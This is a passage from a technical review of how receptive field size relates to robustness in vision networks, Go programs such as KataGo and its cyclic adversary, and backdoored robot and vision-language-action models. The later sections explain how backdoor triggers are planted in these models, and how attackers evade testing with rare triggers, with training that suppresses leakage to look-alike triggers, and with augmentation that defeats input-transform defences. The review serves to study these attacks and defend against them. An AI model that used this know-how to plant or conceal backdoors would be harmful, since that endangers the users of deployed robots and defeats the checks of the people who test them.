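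Wang and colleagues came to similar conclusions with four variants of ResNet. They increased the depthwise kernels from 3×3 to as much as 13×13 and trained every network the same way. Larger kernels generally improved accuracy on ordinary images and on four datasets of corrupted or unfamiliar images, with diminishing returns. None of the four datasets involves an adversarial attack. In most variants, the larger kernels added only about 0.3 billion operations to a total of about 4.6 billion, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gains.

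Changes that don't affect the receptive field can improve robustness just as much. When Wang and colleagues removed two of the three activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) from each block, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 41.9 to 45.3 per cent.

### Larger kernels under adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a network's training so that it learns to classify them correctly. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, used it to compare kernel sizes in residual networks. Their networks had three stages, each with 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 or 9×9 kernels, which gives $4^3 = 64$ combinations. They trained all 64 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32×32-pixel images) and on Tiny-ImageNet (64×64). The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

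The networks were tested with FGSM, PGD and two other attacks, including AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four methods. Larger kernels did not generally make the networks more robust. A lack of capacity can't explain this, because a 9×9 kernel has nine times as many weights as a 3×3 one.

Huang and colleagues then enlarged the images. At 128×128 pixels, larger kernels began to improve robustness noticeably, especially on Tiny-ImageNet. But the networks were consistently less robust on enlarged images than on smaller ones, so the researchers still recommend 3×3 kernels.

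Enlarging an image adds no detail. When a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels, a 9×9 kernel covers a square only about two original pixels wide. The larger kernels may therefore have restored some of the coverage lost in the enlargement. Photographs with real detail at 128×128 would be a better test of whether large kernels help at higher resolutions.

Networks with narrower receptive fields can even be more robust. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reduced the strides in an 18-layer ResNet, which makes the receptive field grow more slowly. They trained the network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, using the same limit of 8/255. The table lists the stride at the start of each of the four stages. The receptive fields are calculated with the formula for the usual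 version of this network.

| Strides | Final receptive field | Final feature map | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 213 pixels | 2×2 | 78.5% | 49.1% |
| 1-2-2-2 (standard) | 109 | 4×4 | 82.6% | 53.5% |
| 1-1-2-2 | 61 | 8×8 | 84.1% | 55.4% |
| 1-1-1-2 | 41 | 16×16 | 82.7% | 55.0% |

The network with the 61-pixel field was the most accurate with and without an attack. It also scored 51.2 per cent against AutoAttack, compared with 49.7 per cent for the standard version. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so a 61-pixel field covers almost the whole image from any position, and a wider one adds little except padding.

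Smaller strides also produce larger feature maps. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the final averaging step, where disturbances in many cells can cancel out. Their proof assumes that the disturbances are random and independent. An attacker would try to push them all in the same direction, so the proof does not explain the results under attack. The experiments still support the change in design.

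### Removing the wide paths from a rain filter

*Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that remove rain streaks from photographs. The basic block of one such network, JORDER-E, has three parallel paths with dilation factors of 1, 2 and 3. Dilation spaces out the weights in a kernel so it covers a wider area without extra weights. A 3×3 kernel covers 5×5 cells with a dilation factor of 2, and 7×7 with a factor of 3.

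The researchers removed the widest path, then the next widest, and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD. The attack was designed to change the network's output as much as possible while changing each pixel by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255. The table gives averages over these four limits. The first two score columns show how close the output is to the rain-free photograph, in decibels. The last shows how well a second program could label the parts of the street scene in the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher scores are better.

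| Dilation factors kept | Rain100H (480×320 pixels) | RainCityscape (512×256) | Street-scene labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10.91 | 12.89 | 0.280 |
| 1 and 2 | 9.32 | 12.60 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 9.19 | 12.56 | 0.227 |

The network with the widest receptive field was the most robust on every measure, although the street-scene labels improved slightly more when the second path was also removed. Its robustness was still poor, because under attack even the best version produced images worse than the untreated rainy ones in Rain100H, which score 12.05.

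Without an attack, the full network was very slightly worse than the narrower ones on a measure of image structure, so its advantage under attack does not come from better performance in general. But when Yu and colleagues removed a path, they also removed its weights, so the advantage may come from the full network's larger size rather than its wider receptive field. They could have tested this by replacing the wide paths with extra narrow ones.

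The wider field also helped in a network designed to be robust. Removing the varied dilations lowered its score on attacked Rain100H images from 24.46 to 22.08. Removing the adversarial part of its training lowered the score much further, to 15.35.

### More evidence and more ways in

A wide field helps when part of an object is hidden because each unit has more places to find evidence. Suppose someone hides half of the blocks in an image at random. A unit whose receptive field covers $n$ blocks receives no visible evidence with probability

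$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The probability that all $n$ blocks in a unit's receptive field are hidden is 50 per cent for one block, about 6 per cent for four and 0.2 per cent for nine. The probability that all $n$ are visible is the same, so a unit with a wide field almost never receives an undamaged input. It benefits from the wider field only if it has been trained to work with partial evidence.

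A wide field also gives an attacker more pixels to work with. Take a unit that adds up $n$ pixels with weights of equal size $w$. If an attacker shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, the output changes by $n\varepsilon w$. Random noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ partly cancels out and typically changes the output by only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. The attack is therefore stronger than the noise by a factor of

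$$\frac{n\varepsilon w}{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w} = \sqrt{n}$$

The factor is 3 for a 3×3 kernel and 31 for a 31×31 kernel. A network with large kernels can thus average out noise very well and still be vulnerable to an attacker, so good results on ImageNet-C are weak evidence of adversarial robustness. Whether the attacker's effect grows in absolute terms depends on the weights, and it stays the same if the weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

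Kernel size also influences which patterns a network learns. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) found in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small kernels bias networks towards high-frequency patterns, or fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Attacks on such networks contain the same kind of detail. Larger kernels reduced this bias but did not make the networks less susceptible to attacks overall. The reduced bias fits one of Chen and colleagues' tests, in which fairly high-frequency random noise lowered RepLKNet's accuracy by 5.0 points with 31×31 kernels and by 10.6 points with 3×3 kernels.

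Finally, a network with a wider field may be more accurate in general. Xiang and colleagues note that larger fields normally increase a model's capacity, and therefore its accuracy, if there is enough training data. In the ConvNeXt-T experiment, accuracy rose by 2.2 points on ordinary images and 2.9 on ImageNet-R. Much of the ImageNet-R gain may therefore come from this general improvement.

### What else changed in each experiment

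These experiments differ in so many ways that their results can't be combined into one estimate of the effect of field size.

| Study | Threat | Training | Image size | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 3×3 replacement | Corrupted, unfamiliar and partly hidden images | Ordinary | Mostly 224×224 | Fewer parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | Corrupted and unfamiliar images | Ordinary | 224×224 | Slightly more computation |
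| Huang and colleagues | Small changes to every pixel | Adversarial | 32×32 to 128×128 | Up to nine times the weights per kernel |
| Xu and colleagues | Small changes to every pixel | Adversarial | 32×32 | Larger feature maps |
| Yu and colleagues | Small changes to every pixel | Ordinary, then adversarial | 480×320 and 512×256 | Fewer paths and weights |

Comparisons between whole architectures are even harder to interpret, because the training often differs too. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) tested ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S against patches with an optimized texture. DeiT-S did much better at first, but its standard training included strong data augmentation and ResNet-50's did not. One such technique, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, and adding it raised ResNet-50's robustness by 29.4 points. With a second technique added and its receptive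 field unchanged, ResNet-50 reached 52.4 per cent, compared with 47.7 for DeiT-S.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) has the same problem. Its four classifiers were adversarially trained against the same threat, but the ResNet had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three, so any difference in robustness between them could come from the training.

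Few studies measure how far information actually travels in the networks they attack. The theoretical receptive field reveals little about a vision transformer after its first block, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) offers a better measure and pairs it with tests of adversarial robustness. It changes one input point $j$ slightly and records the change $\delta_{ij}$ in every unit $i$, at distance $d_{ij}$ from that point. The average distance that the effect travels is

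$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \delta_{ij}}$$

Two networks with the same theoretical receptive field can have very different values of $\bar d$. Like the effective receptive field, $\bar d$ describes small changes, so it does not limit what a strong attack can do.

### One patch or noise everywhere

Small receptive fields help against a localized patch because it affects only a few features, which PatchGuard can mask. A change of 8/255 to every pixel affects every feature, however small the receptive field, so masking the affected features would leave nothing to classify.

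Good results with hidden objects don't show that a network can resist adversarial patches either. A black block only removes evidence, while an adversarial patch also adds false evidence, which a wide receptive field can spread to distant features. Chen and colleagues did not test RepLKNet against an optimized patch.

Experiments with a robot show a similar difference between concentrated and spread-out damage. *REDACT* (2026) presents a system for robots that use depth images to cross terrain. It compares several predictions about each part of the scene and flags the parts where they disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the number of flags scored 0.95 at separating damaged images from clean ones when simulated vines hid part of the view, but 0.51 when random noise covered the whole image. The score for noise was probably low because the noise disturbed all the predictions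 at once. The robot still coped well with the noise, even with the flagging switched off.

That experiment tested non-adversarial damage and did not vary the receptive field. The kernel and dilation studies varied it, but none involved an agent that acts on what it sees. Comparisons of convolutional and transformer Go programs do involve such agents, but they change the whole architecture, not just the receptive field.

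## Go programs that see the whole board and still miss large groups

The strongest programs for the board game Go play far better than any human, yet they can lose a huge ring-shaped group of stones that a beginner might have saved. The most likely cause is the way the network combines its inputs. A program receives the whole board at every turn, and the board preserves almost everything relevant from earlier moves, so neither a limited view nor poor memory explains the mistake.

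### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19×19 points. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes all its stones. A group is alive if its owner can prevent capture whatever the opponent does. Players score for the area they hold at the end, so capturing one large group can decide a game.

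KataGo, a freely available program, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the board as input and estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. KataGo uses these estimates to guide its search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

### A ring that KataGo fails to save

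Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained another adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This second adversary learned the cyclic attack.

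In this attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones with a connected ring of its own. The adversary meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before move 10. Until move 189, it could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent most of the time and often collapses only one move before the capture.

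More search helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search uses the network's estimates to choose which continuations to examine, so it may barely examine a threat that the network rates as harmless. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary began to beat KataGo with 4,096 visits once its rings took at least three more moves to capture.

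The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, a novice himself, beat it. It wins against KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, which other programs share. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

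### Counting the same liberties twice

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 forum discussion. KataGo's network consists mainly of 3×3 convolutions, so each layer passes information from a point only to its immediate neighbours, which Wu compares to "a game of telephone".

Suppose the network has to count the liberties of a long chain of stones. A stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, adds one liberty of its own, and passes a count of four to the west. Counts travel east in the same way. This works for a chain, or for a group that branches like a tree, because every liberty reaches each stone by only one route.

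In a ring, the messages have no end point and can go round repeatedly. Take a ring of $n$ stones with $\ell$ liberties, each next to only one stone. If the messages travel $k$ steps in both directions, and $k$ is a whole number of laps, each stone arrives at a count of

$$\frac{2k\ell}{n}$$

A ring along the edge of an 8×8 square has 28 stones. If it has two liberties left, then after 56 steps, or two laps, the count is

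$$\frac{2 \times 56 \times 2}{28} = 8$$

The opponent needs only two moves to capture this ring, but a group with eight liberties would usually look safe. (KataGo's network need not do exactly this sum. The example only shows how a method that is right for chains can go badly wrong for rings.)

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so the network sees few examples in training. Small rings are common and a few layers can cover them, so they cause no trouble. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that convolution and the shortage of examples were the main cause.

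His best evidence comes from editing positions. When he opened the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared.

KataGo calculates liberty counts with ordinary code and supplies them to the network as input, so miscounting liberties can't be the whole explanation. The network still has to judge whether a group will survive the coming fight. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) hypothesize more broadly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a convolutional network may learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, one that fails on larger groups.

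This differs from having too small a receptive field. Crossing the board in a straight line takes 18 steps. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers with two 3×3 convolutions each, so information can travel 80 steps. Very small networks do have the simpler problem. A network with only six blocks has twelve 3×3 convolutions, which carry information only 12 steps. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, such a network has too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak when very large groups are at stake.

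### Where the ring shows up in the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo's network. They prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, where the second was made from the first by changing or moving one or two stones to open the ring. In one pair from a real game, this changed the score by at most one point and left the best next move the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

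The researchers then compared the activations, the values that the network's units produce, in each layer. In layer 26, with the main layers numbered up to 41, two or three of the 256 feature maps differed across the entire board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same maps stood out in all three pairs of positions, though more faintly in the pair where the ring was safe. They did not stand out in a fourth pair, where the ring was already open and the altered stone had no effect on it.

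They also compared KataGo before and after it had trained on ring positions. The two versions' activations were similar up to about layer 11 and clearly diverged from about layer 21. By layer 21, information has had roughly 40 steps to cross the board, so a lack of reach is an unlikely explanation. In layer 26, the largest differences were in the same feature maps as before.

This shows where a closed ring affects the network, but not why the network misjudges it. A feature map that correctly signalled a closed ring could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem may start in an earlier layer. They did not test whether altering the feature maps would improve KataGo's judgement.

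### A transformer with the same weakness

If local convolutions cause the problem, a network whose attention layers connect any two points directly should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a 16-layer vision transformer. They trained it by self-play, using a method similar to KataGo's.

The transformer program won two of three games against professional players. With 32,768 visits, it was "just shy of superhuman", according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The researchers then trained the original cyclic adversary further against it. The adapted adversary won 78 per cent of its games, even though the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. A human expert could also carry out the attack.

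The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This adversary loses to amateurs, so even a few wins against a strong program point to a weakness the transformer shares with KataGo. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, which suggests that the distances on a full-size board do not cause the errors.

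Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not cause the weakness, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may have little incentive to explore unusual positions.

The result shows that this blind spot is not limited to convolutional networks. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside KataGo. If rings are so rare in training that learning to handle them brings little benefit, both kinds of network could learn a shortcut instead, and KataGo's might still be the one Wu described.

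### Mixing convolution and attention

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results with ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. The full-size version has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, with a transformer block after every second or third convolutional one. They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks, training both on the same million games between strong human players rather than on self-play.

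To test the networks on rings, the researchers took one position from each of 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. The ring was already on the board, and the network had to find the moves that would save the ring. Each network played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each position.

| Test | Convolution only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks by the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
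| Error in judging who will own each point (lower is better) | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that can run across the whole board. The outcome may depend on a single stone in the far corner. Ju and colleagues froze each trained network, added a small new output that learned to predict whether the group would escape, and tested it on 166,500 ladders. The new output could use only what the frozen network had computed, so ResTNet's higher score shows that its features contain more information about ladders.

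ResTNet was also stronger in ordinary games, winning 60.9 per cent against four older KataGo networks, compared with 53.6 per cent for the convolutional network. Some of its success against the adversary may therefore come from playing better overall, but a seven-point gain in ordinary games seems too small to explain a 46-point drop in successful attacks.

Adding more transformer blocks did not always improve play. Ju and colleagues tested several arrangements of six blocks on a 9×9 board. The best mixture of convolutional and transformer blocks won 60.8 per cent of games, compared with 54.6 per cent for a purely convolutional network and 39.9 per cent for a pure transformer. A network with two transformer blocks, one of them placed first, won only 43.9 per cent, which suggests that it helps to extract local patterns first. The best mixture had fewer parameters than the convolutional network,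 so its advantage did not come from size, although it took about 50 per cent longer to evaluate a position.

The convolutional network in the ring test was also much shallower than KataGo. Its ten blocks let information travel about 20 steps, barely enough to cross the board, and its effective receptive field is probably narrower. Attention may have helped by making up for this lack of depth, in which case a 40-block network might gain less from it.

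### Old positions and new opponents

ResTNet's 24 per cent and the transformer's 78 per cent come from different tests. Ju and colleagues used an adversary that had learned to beat KataGo, and started from positions it had reached against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues kept training the adversary until it found the weaknesses of the program it was playing.

Suppose a program misjudges 5 per cent of all possible kinds of ring. It will fail about 5 per cent of the time on a random sample of them. An attacker who tries 100 kinds, chosen independently, will find at least one that works with probability

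$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The attacker can then use that ring in every game. A test on fixed positions estimates how often the program fails there, while a newly trained adversary searches for failures and triggers them repeatedly.

The history of KataGo's own defence shows how large the difference can be. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, has started from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but adversaries that trained against the improved versions won again:

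| Program | Original adversary | Adapted adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |
| ResTNet | 24% (prepared positions) | Not tested |

Where the table gives both visit counts, the adapted adversary faced a program that searched more and so should have been harder to beat.

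Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating defence and attack, which made the program harder to exploit but did not remove the weakness. The final program beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. The last adversary, with about a quarter as much training as the program, still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, from outside the nine rounds, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

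ResTNet's result is still good evidence that its mixture of blocks helps a network judge familiar kinds of ring. It is an open question whether ResTNet would withstand an adversary trained against it, and Ju and colleagues leave other adversarial strategies to future work.

### Too many kinds of ring

Wu responded to the transformer experiment in *Beyond the board*, a 2024 forum discussion. He pointed out that fights over rings vary in the size of the ring, the condition of the stones inside it, the number of liberties each group has, and other features, which combine into an enormous number of cases. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over to rings, and rings are too rare for it to learn them separately. Each adversary finds one or two cases that work, and its training does not reward it for finding more.

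This would explain why a program trained on one set of rings remains vulnerable to others, and why changing the architecture was not enough. It also suggests training on many more kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues think this might work, but finding the attacks takes a lot of computation. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. They also propose training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a copy of itself.

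In another of their attacks, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. An adversary that used this trick won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids, but when Wu examined the network's output in these positions, its predictions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. He suspects that the network has learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters. The attack doesn't involve rings, and a larger receptive field would not correct the error, since everything relevant is within a few points on the board.

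According to a September 2026 update on the website of KataGo's official training run, training with new transformer models was going well. These models could be a stronger test of the architecture than the 16-layer program, but nobody seems to have published a trial of them against a newly trained cyclic adversary.

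## Backdoor triggers that must come into view

Unlike KataGo, which sees the whole board, a robot with a limited observation window sees only part of its surroundings. If someone has planted a backdoor in its network and left the trigger somewhere in its environment, the backdoor stays inactive until the robot's path brings the trigger into view. This is inconvenient for the attacker but a bigger problem for the tester, because a robot that never sees the trigger behaves normally.

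*BEAT* (2025) describes such a backdoor in a household agent. The agent follows instructions normally until an object such as a knife appears in its first-person view. It might then pick up the knife and put it on the sofa, even though it was told to clean the room. People who see the model do well on standard tasks may download it and use it in their own robots.

### The odds of missing a trigger

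Let $q$ be the probability that the robot sees the trigger in one test episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability that $n$ of them all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A tester who runs 100 episodes therefore has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing a trigger that comes into view once in 100 episodes on average. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 299 episodes.

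The formula also limits what a tester can conclude from a clean record. If the robot always reacts to the trigger and has behaved well in 100 episodes, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that $q$ is below about 3 per cent under the test conditions. After the robot goes into service, the attacker can raise $q$ to nearly 1 by putting the trigger in its path.

Repeating a route adds very little. Suppose 1 per cent of all routes pass the trigger, and the tester picks one route at random and drives it 100 times. The chance of missing the trigger is still 99 per cent. If the attacker introduces the trigger only after deployment, $q$ is zero during testing and no number of test episodes will reveal it. *StepTrigger* (2026) makes the same point about standard validation, although its trigger is a contact state of a legged robot and doesn't have to be seen.

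### A cross made of lava

In LavaWorld, the trigger changed every number in the robot's observation, so the robot could not miss it. Ashcraft and colleagues also built Randomized LavaWorld, where the trigger is part of the scenery. Ten single squares of lava lie at random places in an 11×11 grid, and the robot has the same 7×7 view. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares. When a backdoored robot sees the cross, it is supposed to walk into one of its squares instead of going to the goal.

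This is an in-distribution trigger, because the random placement could produce a cross by itself. It seldom does. If the outer ring of the grid is wall, as is usual in Minigrid, 79 cells remain after leaving out the start and the goal, and a cross fits in 49 places. The expected number of crosses per layout is then

$$49 \times \frac{10 \cdot 9 \cdot 8 \cdot 7 \cdot 6}{79 \cdot 78 \cdot 77 \cdot 76 \cdot 75} \approx 0.00055$$

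or about one in 1,800 layouts. A tester who runs 100 ordinary episodes has only a 5 per cent chance of getting a layout with a cross, and the robot might not see it even then.

Ashcraft and colleagues also built a trigger from three lava squares arranged as an arrowhead. By the same calculation, about one layout in 12 contains an arrowhead pointing in a given direction, if the surrounding squares can hold anything. A trigger that common would interfere with normal performance and might expose the backdoor during testing.

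Another drawback of the arrowhead is that its direction in the robot's view changes as the robot turns. An arrowhead that points north on the map can point in any of four directions in the view. To react to only one map direction, the robot may need a compass, which Minigrid does not normally provide. A cross avoids this problem because it looks the same from all four sides.

The cross is also small enough that the convolutional network's limited receptive field should not prevent the network from detecting it. The cross needs only 3×3 cells, and each unit after the three convolutions covers at least 4×4. The convolutional and fully connected robots did equally well.

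### What the 93 per cent includes

During training, Ashcraft and colleagues put the cross in or near the robot's view so that the robot would see it. Placing the cross at random was less reliable because the robot sometimes reached the goal without seeing it. Even a backdoored robot should go to the goal if it never sees the cross, so the researchers recorded whether the cross had come into view and scored each episode accordingly.

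| Robots | Reached the goal, no cross | Met the backdoor criterion, with a cross |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, convolutional | 100% | 25% |
| Clean, fully connected | 100% | 23% |
| Backdoored, convolutional | 100% | 93% |
| Backdoored, fully connected | 100% | 93% |

Clean robots met the criterion about a quarter of the time, although nobody had trained them to walk into lava. Ashcraft and colleagues do not explain the figure. The most likely reason is that the cross stayed out of view in about a quarter of the episodes, and the robots got credit for reaching the goal in those episodes. Results from two of the team's other environments support this explanation. The robot always senses the trigger there, and clean robots met the criterion only 2 to 5 per cent of the time.

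If this is right, and backdoored robots saw the cross as often as clean ones, the convolutional robots walked into it in about

$$93 - 25 = 68$$

per cent of all episodes, which is 91 per cent of the episodes in which they saw it. The attack success rate for the same robots could then be 93, 91 or 68 per cent, depending on how the researchers count the episodes without a view of the cross. A study of this kind should report how often the trigger came into view along with the success rate.

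The 93 per cent also applies only to robots that had learned both behaviours well. In a larger set of training runs, Ashcraft and colleagues required a success rate of 95 per cent. All 496 clean robots reached it, but only 99 of the 741 backdoored ones did (13 per cent). With the LavaWorld trigger, which changed the whole observation, 54 per cent reached it. A trigger in the scenery was evidently harder to teach, but this gives limited protection against an attacker who controls the training and can discard failures. If each run independently has a 13 per cent chance of success, 20 runs have about a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one working backdoor.

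One of the two environments where the trigger is always sensed uses a simulated three-wheeled robot with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, in this case all the way round. Its trigger is a pair of moving blocks that keep fixed positions relative to the robot. Here 239 of 240 backdoored robots reached the 95 per cent mark. Constant visibility may have made the backdoor easier to learn, but the task and the training method were different too. (The other environment is Colorful Memory, where the robot has to pass the trigger to finish.)

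Both lava worlds are symbolic grids, in which the robot receives the same number for "lava" from every distance and angle. A camera's image of a trigger changes with the lighting and the viewpoint, so the 93 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a physical object would work.

### Objects that resemble the trigger

A backdoor may also react to things that only look like its trigger, which makes it easier to discover. Chang, Kanhere and colleagues (2026) call this trigger leakage in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to give a fixed wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain icon or short text. The trigger appeared in 3 per cent of the training examples.

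The icon activated the backdoor 99.4 per cent of the time. Two similar icons that the model had not learned as triggers activated it 99.2 and 99.6 per cent of the time. The text trigger worked 98.6 per cent of the time, and two near copies worked 90.4 and 94.4 per cent of the time. On images without any trigger, the model gave the planted answer only 1.4 per cent of the time.

Leakage can change a tester's odds considerably. Suppose the exact trigger comes into view in 0.1 per cent of episodes, and similar objects come into view in another 2 per cent and activate the backdoor 95 per cent of the time. The chance that an episode reveals the backdoor rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent:

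$$0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.02$$

The probability that 100 episodes reveal nothing falls from 90 per cent to 13.

Testers can't count on this, because an attacker can also train the model to ignore near copies of the trigger. In an image-editing task, Chang and colleagues found that this training lowered leakage for text triggers from more than 72 per cent to about 20 per cent for InternVL and to zero for Qwen2.5-VL.

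### A few pixels to one side

A trigger in full view can still fail if it is in the wrong part of the image. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in classifiers for the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. Their trigger was a 3×3 square, always in the same place during training. The attack worked every time when the square was in that place in a test image, but the success rate dropped below 50 per cent when they moved it by two or three pixels.

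A moving camera produces much larger shifts. If its view is 60 degrees wide, turning it about 6 degrees moves a distant object by a tenth of the image width, or three pixels in these images. As Li, Zhai and colleagues noted in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), the distance and angle between the camera and the object vary in practice, so a physical trigger seldom appears exactly where it did in training.

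This sensitivity is a little surprising, since a convolutional network applies the same kernels everywhere in the image. But strides make the features depend on exact pixel positions, and padding marks the border. The trigger was also always in the same place during training, so the network was never trained to respond to it elsewhere. Li and colleagues did not test which of these factors mattered.

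They turned the weakness into a defence by changing each image before the classifier processed it. For one network, mirroring the image lowered the attack success rate from 100 to 1.1 per cent and accuracy on normal images from 91.9 to 91.0 per cent. Shrinking the image slightly and padding it at random lowered the success rate to 1.6 per cent but reduced accuracy more. Mirroring had no effect on another attack whose trigger was symmetrical.

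An attacker can defeat this defence by randomly moving and mirroring the poisoned images during training. When Li and colleagues did this, the attack with the square again worked 100 per cent of the time against every version of the defence. The modified attack also fooled the classifier when printed images were photographed from near and far, where the original attack had failed, but they tested this on only a few images.

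More recent attacks on vision-language models tolerate changes in trigger position much better. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) tested four trigger sizes in six placements, one of them random, and reports that the attack remained effective in all 24 combinations. When Chang and colleagues moved their triggers, the success rate fell only from 99.4 to 95.5 per cent for the icon and from 98.6 to 98.5 per cent for the text. The rate for the third trigger, an optimized patch, fell from 79.8 to 68.5 per cent.

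### Triggers for robot arms

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *BadVLA* (2025) planted a backdoor in such models and varied the trigger's position and size. Moving the trigger between the centre, top left and bottom right of the image made almost no difference, but a trigger that covered 1 per cent of the image worked less often than one that covered 5 or 10 per cent. A small object far from the camera may therefore be in view without activating the backdoor, so the attacker has to consider distance as well as line of sight.

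"Success" can mean different things in these attacks. *TMT* (2026) shows three backdoored models in a simulated task where the robot should put soup and tomato sauce into a basket. With the BadVLA trigger in view, the robot moves away from the objects. With the GoBA backdoor, it picks up a "toxic box" instead, and with DropVLA, it opens its gripper at the wrong moment. If any failed task counts as a successful attack, ordinary failures count too, so the result has to be compared with the robot's success rate when no trigger is present.

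The BadVLA attack also works on a physical robot. *TrustVLA* (2026) reports tests on an arm with two cameras and a purple block as the trigger. With the block present, the robot completed each of two tasks once in 30 attempts. A defence that locates the trigger in the image and paints over it raised the successes to 15 and 24 out of 30, so the trigger must have caused many of the failures.

The trigger's placement may still matter when the attacker can alter only a few training examples. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisons 1 per cent of the data and optimizes the trigger's position, size and texture.

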